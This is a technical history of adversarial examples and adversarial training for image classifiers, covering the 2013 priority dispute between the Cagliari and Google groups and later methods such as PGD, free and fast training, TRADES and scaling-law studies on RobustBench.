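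Their own history begins in 2004 with attacks on spam filters. They mention an earlier experiment by Matsumoto and others, who fooled fingerprint recognition with fake prints made from plastic-like materials. They argue that deep-learning researchers have since rediscovered several results from security research, including surrogate models, attacks that aim for confident errors, and iterative attacks with projection. Their timeline shows the two literatures side by side and connects matching results with dashed lines.

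Biggio and Roli had a stake in this history, because both co-authored the 2013 Cagliari attack paper and several of the matches lead back to it, but they did not accuse anyone of copying. They described the Cagliari and Google findings as a "parallel discovery" by groups with different aims, and cited a lecture in which Ian Goodfellow gave the same account.

### Goodfellow's acknowledgement

Goodfellow gave that lecture at Stanford. Chadha's notes on it, *What are adversarial examples*, list the earlier work with the Cagliari paper first and the Google paper second.

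Goodfellow had already used this order more than a year before *Wild Patterns*. In *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, a guest lecture at Berkeley, Goodfellow (2016) showed a timeline in which Dalvi and colleagues fooled a spam filter in 2004, Biggio fooled neural networks in 2013, Szegedy fooled ImageNet classifiers "imperceptibly" the same year, and in 2014 Goodfellow added an attack that needed little computation. Goodfellow (2017) showed the same timeline in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy*, a talk at a US Army Research Office workshop. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had also cited Dalvi and both 2013 papers in their 2016 study of printed adversarial examples.

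In the notes to his 2018 keynote lecture, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow wrote that Szegedy's and Biggio's discoveries were concurrent and that Biggio's group published first. His earliest written record of Szegedy's finding was a 2012 e-mail from Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher at the University of Montreal.

Goodfellow and the Cagliari researchers therefore agree that the discoveries were independent and that the Cagliari paper came out first. There seems to have been no open quarrel.

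### Dates and definitions

The order of discovery may have been the reverse. Szegedy remembers noticing the effect in 2011, and Bengio's e-mail suggests that he had noticed it by 2012. Biggio and Roli trace their attack to reading the malware paper that Šrndić and Laskov presented in February 2013, although Laskov was already working with Biggio, so the Cagliari group may have seen a draft earlier. If these accounts are right, the Google group probably noticed the effect first, but the evidence is thin, consisting of Szegedy's memory and Goodfellow's description of a private e-mail.

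Even the gap between the publications depends on how they are dated. The Cagliari group presented its paper in September 2013, about three months before the Google paper went online. Biggio and Roli count only peer-reviewed publication on their timeline, which moves the Google paper to 2014 and widens the gap to about seven months. Counting only preprints would put the Google paper first by more than three years, because the Cagliari group did not post a preprint until August 2017. That rule would make little sense, because the conference paper was already available.

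Who was first depends more on the definition of an adversarial example. Goodfellow says he coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, where it meant an image with a very small change. By 2017 he preferred a definition that covers any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, however large the change and whether or not the attack succeeds. The history begins with Szegedy and colleagues under the old definition, but in 2004 at the latest under the new one, which includes spam messages padded with innocent words. Biggio and Roli use the term in the broader sense when they call the altered spam of 2004 and 2005 the first adversarial examples against linear spam filters.

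The answer to "Who was first?" therefore depends on which claim is meant. The table also includes two papers from November 2015 that formulate the training of robust neural networks as a min-max problem: *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, by Huang, Xu and colleagues at the University of Alberta, and *Understanding Adversarial Training*, by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban at Yale.

| Claim | Credited to, and by whom | Earliest evidence | Date |
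|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a learned classifier | Dalvi and colleagues, by Biggio and Roli | Attacks on naive Bayes spam filters by Dalvi and colleagues and by Graham-Cumming | 2004 |
| Gradient attack on a nonlinear classifier | Biggio and colleagues, by Biggio | Evasion of RBF machines and small neural networks that detect PDF malware | September 2013 |
| Imperceptible change that fools a deep network | Szegedy and colleagues, by Goodfellow | Photographs altered to fool AlexNet | December 2013 |
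| Transfer, same type of classifier | Biggio and colleagues, by Biggio and Roli | Surrogates trained on 100 files | September 2013 |
| Transfer, different types of classifier | Szegedy and colleagues, by Goodfellow, who credits them with transfer in general | Digits altered for one classifier and tested on others | December 2013 |
| Iterative attack with projection | Biggio and colleagues, by Biggio | Algorithm 1 of the Cagliari paper | September 2013 |
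| Adversarial training | Dalvi and colleagues, by Biggio and Roli | Spam filters retrained in a repeated game; for neural networks, the digit experiment of Szegedy and colleagues | 2004; December 2013 |
| Min-max objective for neural networks | Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, by Biggio | Explicit formulas by Huang, Xu and colleagues and by Shaham and colleagues | November 2015 |

The 2004 entries cover published experiments. Spammers were already disguising their messages by then, so the first person to fool a learned filter was probably an unidentified spammer.

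### Nonlinear classifiers and the disputed digits

The Cagliari attack combined two things that others had done separately. In 2002 Polina Golland used the gradient of a kernel classifier to show what distinguishes two groups of examples, without trying to fool the classifier. In 2012 Nelson and others evaded "convex-inducing" classifiers, for which the inputs with one of the two labels form a single region without dents or holes. Their attack already covered some nonlinear classifiers, such as a detector that accepts everything inside a sphere, but it worked by querying the classifier and needed a boundary of this simple kind.

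Biggio and colleagues acknowledged both predecessors. They went further by using gradients for evasion, which let them attack any classifier with a differentiable score. Biggio had also worked on evading linear classifiers in 2010, and he and Roli describe the 2013 formula as an extension of that work.

Biggio and Roli also claim that the 2013 paper contained the first adversarial examples on handwritten digits "against nonlinear learning algorithms". But the paper describes its digit classifier as linear. In his 2025 talk, Biggio again said it had a nonlinear RBF kernel. Unless the paper's description is wrong, the first adversarial digits against nonlinear classifiers were those of Szegedy and colleagues.

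The Cagliari group evaded neural networks three months before Szegedy and colleagues, so it is also wrong to credit the latter with the first successful attack on one. Goodfellow's entry for Biggio, "fool neural nets", is accurate. But the Cagliari group's networks were tiny, with one hidden layer of 5 or 20 units. Nobody in this debate disputes that Szegedy and colleagues were the first to show that a network good enough to recognise photographs would fail on a picture that looked unchanged.

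### Two claims to transfer

In his 2018 notes, Goodfellow credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing transfer, while Biggio and Roli credit the Cagliari paper. Biggio and Roli's claim is correct for the case they limit it to, a "gray-box setting" in which the attacker knows the learning algorithm and trains a copy of the classifier on different data.

In another passage they go further and cite the 2013 paper as the first to show transfer "between learning algorithms". The paper did not test this, because every surrogate was the same type of classifier as its target. Szegedy and colleagues tested it with their digit classifiers. The two teams established different parts of the result, and neither had much evidence about large networks.

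Biggio and Roli also see the Cagliari method in a later attack by Nicolas Papernot and others, who used a surrogate to break defensive distillation. The Cagliari group had trained its surrogates on the target's outputs, and had suggested using the query methods of Lowd and Meek and of Nelson to choose a small but representative set of inputs. Papernot and his co-authors carried out this kind of search for deep networks and fooled classifiers hosted by Amazon, Google and the start-up MetaMind. The method had a precedent, but the evidence that it worked on commercial services was new.

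### The smallest change or the most confident error

The Google attack has more in common with the early spam attacks than with the Cagliari one. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would cause a misclassification, as Dalvi and colleagues had done with their "minimum cost camouflage". The Cagliari group had rejected this aim and instead looked for the most confident misclassification possible within a limit on the size of the change.

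Biggio's 2025 timeline labels both the spam attacks and the Google attack as "minimum-distance" evasion. A later slide in the same talk instead presents the Google attack as gradient descent on a loss within a fixed budget, which is close to the Cagliari formula. But in the Google attack, Szegedy and colleagues set no budget and used L-BFGS, which the Cagliari paper had also mentioned as a possible method.

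Biggio and Roli argue that the most confident error within a budget is the better test of security. In their view, minimally altered examples show only how a classifier copes with an average amount of change, whereas a tester needs to know the worst case at each budget. This is a fair criticism of the Google paper, which reported average distortions, but the minimum change each image needs can also be used to calculate accuracy at every budget. If four images need changes of at least 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.12 to fool a classifier, changes of up to 0.06 fool two of them, so robust accuracy at that budget is 50%.

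Their argument is stronger for transfer attacks, since an input that barely fools a surrogate model may not fool the target. They say that Carlini and Wagner's attack, which broke several defences, was similar to their own earlier ones because it too could aim for confident errors. This is only partly true, since Carlini and Wagner let the attacker choose how far the wrong class must lead but still looked for the smallest change that achieved this lead.

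### Projection before PGD

The Cagliari paper has the clearest claim here, because its algorithm already included the projection step that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio used in 2016 in the form of clipping.

Mathematicians had studied projected gradient descent since the 1960s, and anyone trained in optimisation would think of it for a problem that limits the size of the perturbation. Independent rediscovery is therefore easy to believe, and the claim can only be about who first used the method against a classifier.

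Biggio divides the credit in a similar way on his 2025 timeline. He lists the projected attack among his own group's 2013 contributions, and credits Kurakin and colleagues with the "basic iterative attack" and Mądry and colleagues with adding noise before the first step. This random start is a small change to the algorithm, but it let the MIT group run the attack from many points and compare the results.

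### Retraining on attacks, and who moves first

Biggio and Roli trace adversarial training back to Dalvi and colleagues. They say that Dalvi and colleagues repeatedly retrained their 2004 adversary-aware filter on simulated attacks, and call this "not very different" from adversarial training. However, the filter that Dalvi and colleagues trained on altered messages was an ordinary one, in a different experiment in the same paper, their repeated game. The results were unstable. Lowd and Meek had more success with such retraining in 2005.

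How much this resembles the later work depends on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Goodfellow distinguishes the two cases in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. If the attacker moves first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. Goodfellow considers this case little more interesting than ordinary data augmentation (adding altered copies of examples to the training data). If the defender moves first, the attacker can study the finished model and adapt, which Goodfellow calls extremely difficult to defend against.

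Lowd and Meek's test belongs to the first kind, because they did not search for new good words after retraining. They can claim an early success in training on attacks, but they did not show that the retrained model withstands an attacker who responds to it. Szegedy and colleagues did not show this either, since they did not measure resistance. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy measured it only against the one-step attack they had trained with. On his timeline, Biggio uses the words "first successful use" only for Mądry and colleagues, whose networks resisted many attack algorithms.

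The Cagliari group has only a small claim here, because it proposed such training in 2013 but did not try it.

### The min-max papers of 2015

Worst-case training was well known before anyone applied it to neural networks. The Cagliari paper cites Globerson and Roweis (2006) and Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2010) for a "min-max approach". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy wrote in 2014 that adversarial training could be seen as minimising the worst-case error, although they minimised an average of the losses on clean and FGSM images.

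Both the Yale group and Huang, Xu and colleagues made the worst-case loss their training objective, in papers posted about a week apart. Their formula is the same as the one Mądry and colleagues used in 2017, except that the notation differs and it sums over the training images instead of averaging over all possible images.

They differ in how they approached the inner maximum. Both 2015 papers treated the loss as linear near each image, which gives the best change in one step. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and c is the budget, that change is c·sign(g) (FGSM) when c limits each pixel and c·g/‖g‖₂ when c limits the L2 distance. The method therefore had the same weakness as Google's one-step training.

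Mądry and colleagues cited both papers and did not claim to have invented the formula. They claimed as their own contribution the use of many-step attacks and the evidence that such attacks come close to solving the inner problem. They also criticised the earlier tests for relying on FGSM alone. One of the two papers had reported 70% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. No classifier can achieve that against the worst-case attack, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every digit into the same grey image. The classifier has to give that image a single label, which will be right for only about a tenth of the digits.

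Biggio leaves both 2015 papers out of his timeline. He credits Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy with a "maximin formulation", with adversarial examples "generated iteratively in the inner loop". Their attack took a single step, so "iteratively" is accurate only in that the program made new examples throughout training. "Maximin" would mean that the attacker commits to a change before the developer chooses the weights. It is presumably a slip, since Biggio gives the formula in the correct order elsewhere in the talk.

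### Citations, courses and awards

Biggio and Roli had reason to complain about the early deep-learning papers. Szegedy and colleagues cited thirteen works, on topics such as speech recognition, image classification and the interpretation of network units, but none on security. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy cited no security research in 2014 either. This fits Goodfellow's account of independent discovery, but readers who traced references back from later papers would not have found the spam or malware literature.

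Goodfellow's 2016 lecture and the printing study show that the practice changed before *Wild Patterns* appeared, at least among those closest to the discovery. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner cited the two 2013 papers together in 2018. In the 2019 revision of its paper, the MIT group noted that research on adversarial machine learning began before deep networks were widely used, and referred readers to an overview of the earlier work.

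Other researchers took longer to recognize the earlier work. Biggio and Roli were particularly struck that one paper presented adversarial examples as a new threat to malware detectors, since malware detection was the main subject of the 2013 Cagliari paper.

Goodfellow's notes suggest why the deep-learning paper drew so much more attention. Until about 2013, machine learning made so many mistakes on ordinary inputs that few researchers were interested in mistakes on specially designed ones. Once networks began to match people on some image benchmarks, it was surprising to see one label a picture of a school bus as an ostrich. If this explanation is right, the Google paper became famous because its examples fooled networks that were otherwise accurate, and an earlier attack on a PDF filter could not have had the same effect.

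University courses differ on who was first. Slides for a 2021 computer science course at the University of Washington state that Szegedy and colleagues "first introduced" adversarial examples. This is correct about the name but misleading about the idea. Dalvi and colleagues had written their 2004 paper at the same university. Slides for a 2023 course at Northeastern University list the two 2013 papers together and date the first attacks on machine learning to 2004.

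Both groups have since received recognition, though not always for the papers in question. The Cagliari group won an ICML Test of Time award in 2022 for its poisoning attack. Biggio's 2025 slides also list a best-paper award and a 2021 medal from the journal *Pattern Recognition* for *Wild Patterns*, but no award for the evasion paper. When the ICLR conference gave its first Test of Time awards in 2024, the paper by Szegedy and colleagues was runner-up to a 2013 paper by Diederik Kingma and Max Welling on variational autoencoders, a type of generative model.

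## 2018–2026: Scaling up adversarial training for image classifiers

PGD training takes much more computation than ordinary training because the attack runs inside the training loop. With K attack steps per weight update, the factor is roughly K + 1, though a little lower in practice, probably because an attack step doesn't need the gradient for the weights. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) timed the MIT group's seven-step training on CIFAR-10 at 5,418 minutes (almost four days), 6.9 times as long as the 780 minutes for ordinary training.

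ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and each image has about 50 times as many pixel values. Few groups had enough computing power for PGD training on ImageNet. Google's logit-pairing team had used 53 graphics processors (GPUs). Other groups then either used more computing power or looked for ways to reduce the amount needed.

### 128 GPUs at Facebook

Cihang Xie, a student at Johns Hopkins University, worked on adversarial training for ImageNet classifiers during an internship at Facebook. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained the classifiers against a 30-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to 16 brightness levels. Training on 128 Nvidia V100 GPUs took 38 hours for a 101-layer network and 52 hours, or about 6,700 GPU-hours, for a 152-layer network.

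Xie and colleagues had noticed that a barely visible change to the pixels grows as it passes through the layers of an ordinary network, until parts of the picture with nothing relevant in them produce strong signals. They added new blocks to average this noise away. A block replaces the signal at each position with a weighted average of the signals at all positions, giving more weight to similar ones. It then passes the result through a small trainable layer and adds it to the original signal, so that the network can keep useful detail.

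The table gives accuracy against attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label:

| Network | Clean images | 10-step PGD | 2,000-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 layers, adversarial training only | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| 152 layers, with denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

The blocks helped by about three percentage points in every column. Blocks with the same number of extra weights but no averaging helped less, so the gain did not come from size alone. But most of the progress came from plain adversarial training at large scale. Under a ten-step attack, Google's logit-pairing network had reached only 27.9% accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues had suspected in 2016 that iterative training on ImageNet might need much larger networks. The Facebook result fits that guess, though Xie and colleagues also used more attack steps and a different training recipe.

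An entry based on Xie and colleagues' method won a 2018 contest with 50.6% accuracy, against 40.8% for the runner-up. The contest counted an image as correct only if the network withstood all 48 attackers, whose methods it had never seen. The white-box figures are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear, because Xie and colleagues trained and tested with attacks that aimed for one particular wrong label. MIT researchers had already criticised logit pairing for the same weakness.

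### Two gradients from one backward pass

Shafahi and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, instead tried to reduce the computation that adversarial training requires. US defence and intelligence agencies funded much of their work. The team noted that the backward pass that computes the weight gradient can also produce the input gradient with almost no extra computation. PGD training uses only one of these gradients in each pass, changing only the image in the attack passes and only the weights in the last pass.

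Their "free" training uses each backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the image. The program then updates the weights and moves the altered image one step in the direction that raises the loss. One step makes a weak attack, so the program trains on the same batch m times in a row, and the changes to the images build up. To keep the total computation the same, it makes fewer passes through the data, for example 25 instead of 200 when m = 8. The attack on each new batch starts from the changes left over from the previous batch.

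These are the results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 brightness levels:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 100-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.2% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.8% | 40.4% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.2% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.3% | 45.3% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, free training matched PGD training in a seventh of the time. Repeating batches reduces clean accuracy somewhat, because the network trains on less varied data in any given period.

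On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues trained a 50-layer network in under 50 hours on one workstation with four GPUs. It classified 64.4% of clean images correctly and 43.4% under an attack that could aim for any wrong label. The attack could change each pixel by only 2 brightness levels, so the result is weak evidence of how the method compares with Facebook's. In a direct comparison at 4 levels, a network trained with two-step PGD kept 36.3% accuracy and one trained with free training kept 31.8%, though the PGD run took about three and a half times as long.

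### One step, and a sudden collapse

At Carnegie Mellon University, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, asked why free training worked at all when each of its steps was so much like FGSM, which had failed as a training attack. They suspected the starting point. FGSM starts at the original image, whereas free training starts from an image that the program has already altered. So they tried FGSM with a random start, drawing a change between −ε and ε for every pixel value, taking one signed gradient step and clipping the result to the budget. The table shows how much depended on the details:

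| Training attack on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of ε from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| One step of ε from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step of 1.25ε from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 2ε from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Tramèr and colleagues had trained on a random-step attack in 2017 without lasting success, but their random step was more restricted. Wong and colleagues used a verification program on small digit classifiers to check that the new networks were not just hiding their gradients. They proved that the one-step network was 96.8% accurate against any change of up to 0.1 per pixel, and that the PGD network was 96.7% accurate.

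They reported training a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, where free training had needed 10 hours. Most of that saving came from a smaller network, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, rather than from the attack. All three were borrowed from a contest in fast ordinary training. With the same changes, seven-step PGD reached 45% in 17 minutes, and with longer training it became more robust than any one-step method. On ImageNet, one-step training took 12 hours on four GPUs and matched the robustness of free training, but its clean accuracy was 60.9%, compared with 64.4% for free training.

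The two zeros in the table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named "catastrophic overfitting". Training seems to go well, and then accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images. It looks like a more abrupt form of the gradient masking that Tramèr and colleagues had found in Google's one-step networks. A developer can catch it by periodically running PGD on a few training images, and can stop training when accuracy falls. With early stopping, the two failed runs reached about 39% and 40% accuracy under PGD, but only about 71% clean accuracy.

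Wong and colleagues thought that the failed attacks produced too narrow a range of examples, with every pixel value changed by exactly ε. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tested this with a modified version of ten-step PGD training. It reached 50.6% accuracy, compared with 50.5% for the standard version, so variety did not seem to matter. The paper suggests instead that a random start helps because it makes the total change smaller, and a linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over a short distance.

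The calculated sizes of the changes are consistent with the table. After a random start and a step of ε, some pixel values end up short of the permitted limit, so the typical L2 length of the change is about 82% of the maximum. With a step of 1.25ε, it is about 89%. A step of 2ε pushes every value to the limit wherever it started, so the change is as long as plain FGSM's, and training collapses with both methods.

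On this account, a random start should stop helping once the budget is large enough, and the same paper found that it does. Longer training can also lead to collapse: *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start only delays it on CIFAR-10, from about the 20th pass through the data to about the 70th. Researchers are still studying the problem, and *SORA* (2026) includes plain FGSM training among its baselines to see whether other methods avoid the collapse. Free training is also still used, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which studies how robust models can help an attacker.

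### The CIFAR-10 record

Training with less compute made experiments easier, but it did not raise the best robust accuracy. Since 2020, researchers have tracked the best results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard introduced in *RobustBench: a standardized adversarial robustness benchmark*. It tests published models with AutoAttack and restricts the kinds of defence it accepts, because some disrupt standard attacks. In late 2020, four of the published defences on its main CIFAR-10 table had robust accuracy below 2%.

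The main advances at a budget of 8/255 were as follows, all measured with AutoAttack or a slightly stronger test:

| Year | What was new | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | 500,000 unlabelled images | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Larger network with extra images | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | Images from a better diffusion model | about 93% | 70.7% |
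| 2024 | Network and dataset sized by scaling laws | 93.7% | 73.7% |

After the first step, clean accuracy and robust accuracy rose together.

### TRADES: splitting the error in two

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, came from Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and other universities, with some links to the start-up Petuum. They divided the robust error, the share of images on which some permitted change produces a wrong label, into two parts:

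robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change can move across the decision boundary. In the leaderboard figures, the MIT network had a natural error of 12.9% and a boundary error of at least 43.1%. The TRADES network had a slightly higher natural error, 15.1%, but a lower boundary error, about 31.8%.

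Accuracy on unaltered inputs and robustness to attack can conflict. Zhang and colleagues gave an example in which inputs lie on a line divided into intervals of width ε, with labels that alternate from one interval to the next. A classifier that follows this pattern is always right on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can make it misclassify any input by moving that input into the next interval. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, and attacks cannot raise that error rate.

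Their method, TRADES, gives each goal its own term:

loss(x, y) + β × max D(p(x), p(x′)) over all permitted x′

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, p(x) and p(x′) are the lists of probabilities the network gives for the clean and altered images, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two lists are. If the network gives a clean image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a change that turns them into 0.85 and 0.15 produces a divergence of 0.01, and one that turns them into 0.6 and 0.4 produces a divergence of 0.23. Training penalises the second change far more, although the predicted label is the same in both cases. A higher β favours robustness over clean accuracy.

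Google's logit pairing had used a similar penalty, but its attack aimed at a chosen wrong label, whereas the TRADES attack searches for the image change that maximizes the penalty itself.

TRADES won a 2018 contest with about 2,000 submissions. Zhang and colleagues reported robust accuracy of about 57% with a slightly smaller budget of 0.031, roughly four points more than RobustBench later measured. Part of the gain over the MIT network did not require a new loss. Wong and colleagues' seven-step PGD run, with a shorter schedule and a smaller network, reached 50.7% under PGD, compared with 45.8% for the MIT network. By late 2020, RobustBench listed a later network by Rice, Wong and Kolter at 53.4%, trained without extra data or the TRADES loss. They had found that PGD training overfits if it goes on too long and that stopping early prevents much of the damage.

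### Half a million images without labels

The wide MIT network had resisted attacks far better on its training images than on new ones, which suggested that it needed more data. Schmidt, a co-author of the MIT paper, had worked with others on a simple statistical model in which robust classification takes many more examples than ordinary classification. If n₀ examples are enough for an ordinary classifier with d features, a robust one needs about ε²√(d/n₀) times as many, ignoring constant factors. With n₀ = 1, ε = 0.25 and a million features, that is roughly 60 times as many.

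Labels are expensive, but Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that the extra examples don't need labels in this model. The five researchers, including Schmidt, worked at Stanford and Berkeley. Intuitively, robustness requires a network to give the same answer when an image changes slightly, and a developer can train for that without knowing the correct label.

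They applied the idea to CIFAR-10 in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled images.
2. Use it to label 500,000 similar images from the web collection from which CIFAR-10 originally came.
3. Train a new network on all 550,000 images with the TRADES loss.

Robust accuracy under the strongest attack they tried rose from 55.4% for the earlier TRADES network to 62.5%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. A network trained on the same extra data without adversarial training was 96.4% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate under attack. On a collection of house-number photographs, replacing the guessed labels with the true ones added at most one percentage point, so almost all the benefit came from the images themselves.

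DeepMind researchers independently reached much the same conclusion. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reported a gain of 4 points from uncurated, unlabelled images. On RobustBench, its network scored 56.0% robust accuracy and 86.5% clean accuracy. CIFAR-10 is an easy case for both methods because half a million images from the same source were already available.

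### Larger networks and generated images

DeepMind took the record in October 2020 with *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), which combined extra images with a 70-layer network. RobustBench's entries show roughly how much each contributed. With the extra images, a 28-layer network reached 62.8% and the 70-layer network reached 65.9%, so the larger size added 3.1 points. Without the extra images, the 70-layer network reached 57.1%, so the images added 8.7 points.

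In 2021 DeepMind researchers used data augmentation and training images from generative models, so they no longer needed a suitable collection of photographs. The most useful generators were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept nearly the same training method but replaced the older generator with a newer one that produced more realistic images in about 20 steps. The new generator raised the best robust accuracy without outside photographs by 4.58 points, to 70.69%, which was also higher than the result of any method that used such photographs. On CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes, robust accuracy rose by 8.03 points, to 42.67%.

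### How much computation human accuracy would take

At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether more of the same would finish the job. Developers of language models already used scaling laws, formulas fitted to many training runs that predict the loss of a larger one. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted such laws to adversarial training, with a network of N weights and a dataset of D images:

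loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E remains however large both become. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the runs. Because all the training images came from generators, Bartoldson and colleagues also let B and E depend on how realistic the images were. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million images, using seven levels of image quality.

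According to the laws, if the images are good, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the computation, the network should be about three times as large and the dataset about 3.3 times as large. By this standard, Wang and colleagues had used too large a network for their data. A network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained for longer with the same total computation, reached 71.6% robust accuracy, about a point higher than theirs, and 93.1% clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues then used over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train a 94-layer network on 500 million samples, which set the record of 73.71% robust accuracy.

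The laws also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching human performance, estimated at about the same level, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best GPUs of the time. This estimate extrapolates about nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest run, so the exact figure is unreliable. But even if it is a thousand times too high, training would still take about three years on the same GPUs.

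The human figure comes from a small test in which three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best network. Average human accuracy came to 90.46%, assuming that people would get all the other images right. The team judged 727 of the altered images invalid because they no longer showed a clear object or now showed something else, such as a horse that now looked like another animal. If the benchmark left these out, the network would score 79.5% and people about 96.5%.

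Three co-authors are a small sample, and the attacks were not designed to fool people. The images were also hard to begin with. The three did only about 25% better on the unaltered versions, so they mislabelled at least a tenth of those too, and the attack does not explain the whole gap between 90% and 100%. Still, the test undermines the benchmark's assumption that a change of 8 brightness levels never alters what a picture shows. An attack on a robust network has to change the picture in ways that also matter to people, and 8 levels can be enough to do that in a 32-by-32-pixel image.

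### No new record since 2024

The record seems to have stopped improving. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the Livermore network first on RobustBench and Wang and colleagues' network fifth. A month later, *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models on the same table, none published after 2024. This may be partly because researchers have stopped submitting models. But if the scaling laws are even roughly right, a clear improvement using the same approach would cost far more than most groups would spend on a benchmark of small images.

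Recent papers mostly compare methods on networks that are small compared with the record-holding ones. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a gain of 4.99 points for an 18-layer network on its combined measure of several attacks, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. It is unclear whether such gains would hold on a network twenty times the size. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), from a group in Taiwan, trains the classifier to match the internal representations of the diffusion model that generates its training images. It reports consistent improvements across datasets and settings. It is the more likely of the two to matter for a future record, because it aims to make learning from generated images more efficient instead of adding more of them.

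There has been more progress on larger images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that on ImageNet larger models generally have higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack. In 2024 Xie and others extended adversarial training to networks with about a billion weights and to image collections from the web. The same year, researchers at Tübingen, including Croce and Hein, adversarially retrained the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, so that larger vision-language systems could use the robust encoder in place of the original.

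### Adversarial training for ordinary accuracy

Some researchers adopted adversarial training with little concern for defending against attackers. Takeru Miyato and colleagues in Japan introduced virtual adversarial training in 2015. For each image, the method finds the small change that most alters the network's output probabilities, then trains the network to give the same output with and without that change. It is called "virtual" because it uses the network's current output in place of a label, which allows it to work on unlabelled images. Miyato and colleagues used it to improve accuracy when only a few examples had labels.

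The penalty in virtual adversarial training is nearly the one TRADES adopted four years later, and Carmon and colleagues acknowledge the connection. They also tried using virtual adversarial training to improve robustness with their unlabelled images, but it did worse than their own method.

Adversarial training had always lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet. In 2019, Xie, working with Google researchers, suspected that this was because batch normalisation treated clean and adversarial images as one group, although the two produce signals with different averages. Their method, AdvProp, trains on both but keeps separate normalisation values for each. After training, the developer discards the adversarial values and uses the network on ordinary images. AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, one of Google's best classifiers at the time, by 0.7 percentage points. Kurakin and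 colleagues had normalised clean and adversarial images together in 2016 and lost 0.8 points.

AdvProp again made training require much more computation, and *Fast AdvProp* (2022) tried to reduce it by reusing gradients, as free training does. Simply reusing them made training unstable. The network could also exploit information leaking between images, because batch normalisation mixes information within a batch and the program used the same batch for both the attack and training. *Fast AdvProp* divided the images into different subsets to prevent this leak.

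## 2018–2026: Why robust image classifiers were seldom deployed

AdvProp used adversarial training to raise accuracy on ordinary images. There is less evidence, most of it indirect, that companies used adversarial training for its original purpose of protecting deployed image classifiers from attack.

### What practitioners reported

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Most worked in security-sensitive fields such as health care, banking and government. The team asked each organisation which attack would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model theft and only two chose adversarial examples. None chose physical adversarial examples such as altered road signs, perhaps because none worked with cars or drones.

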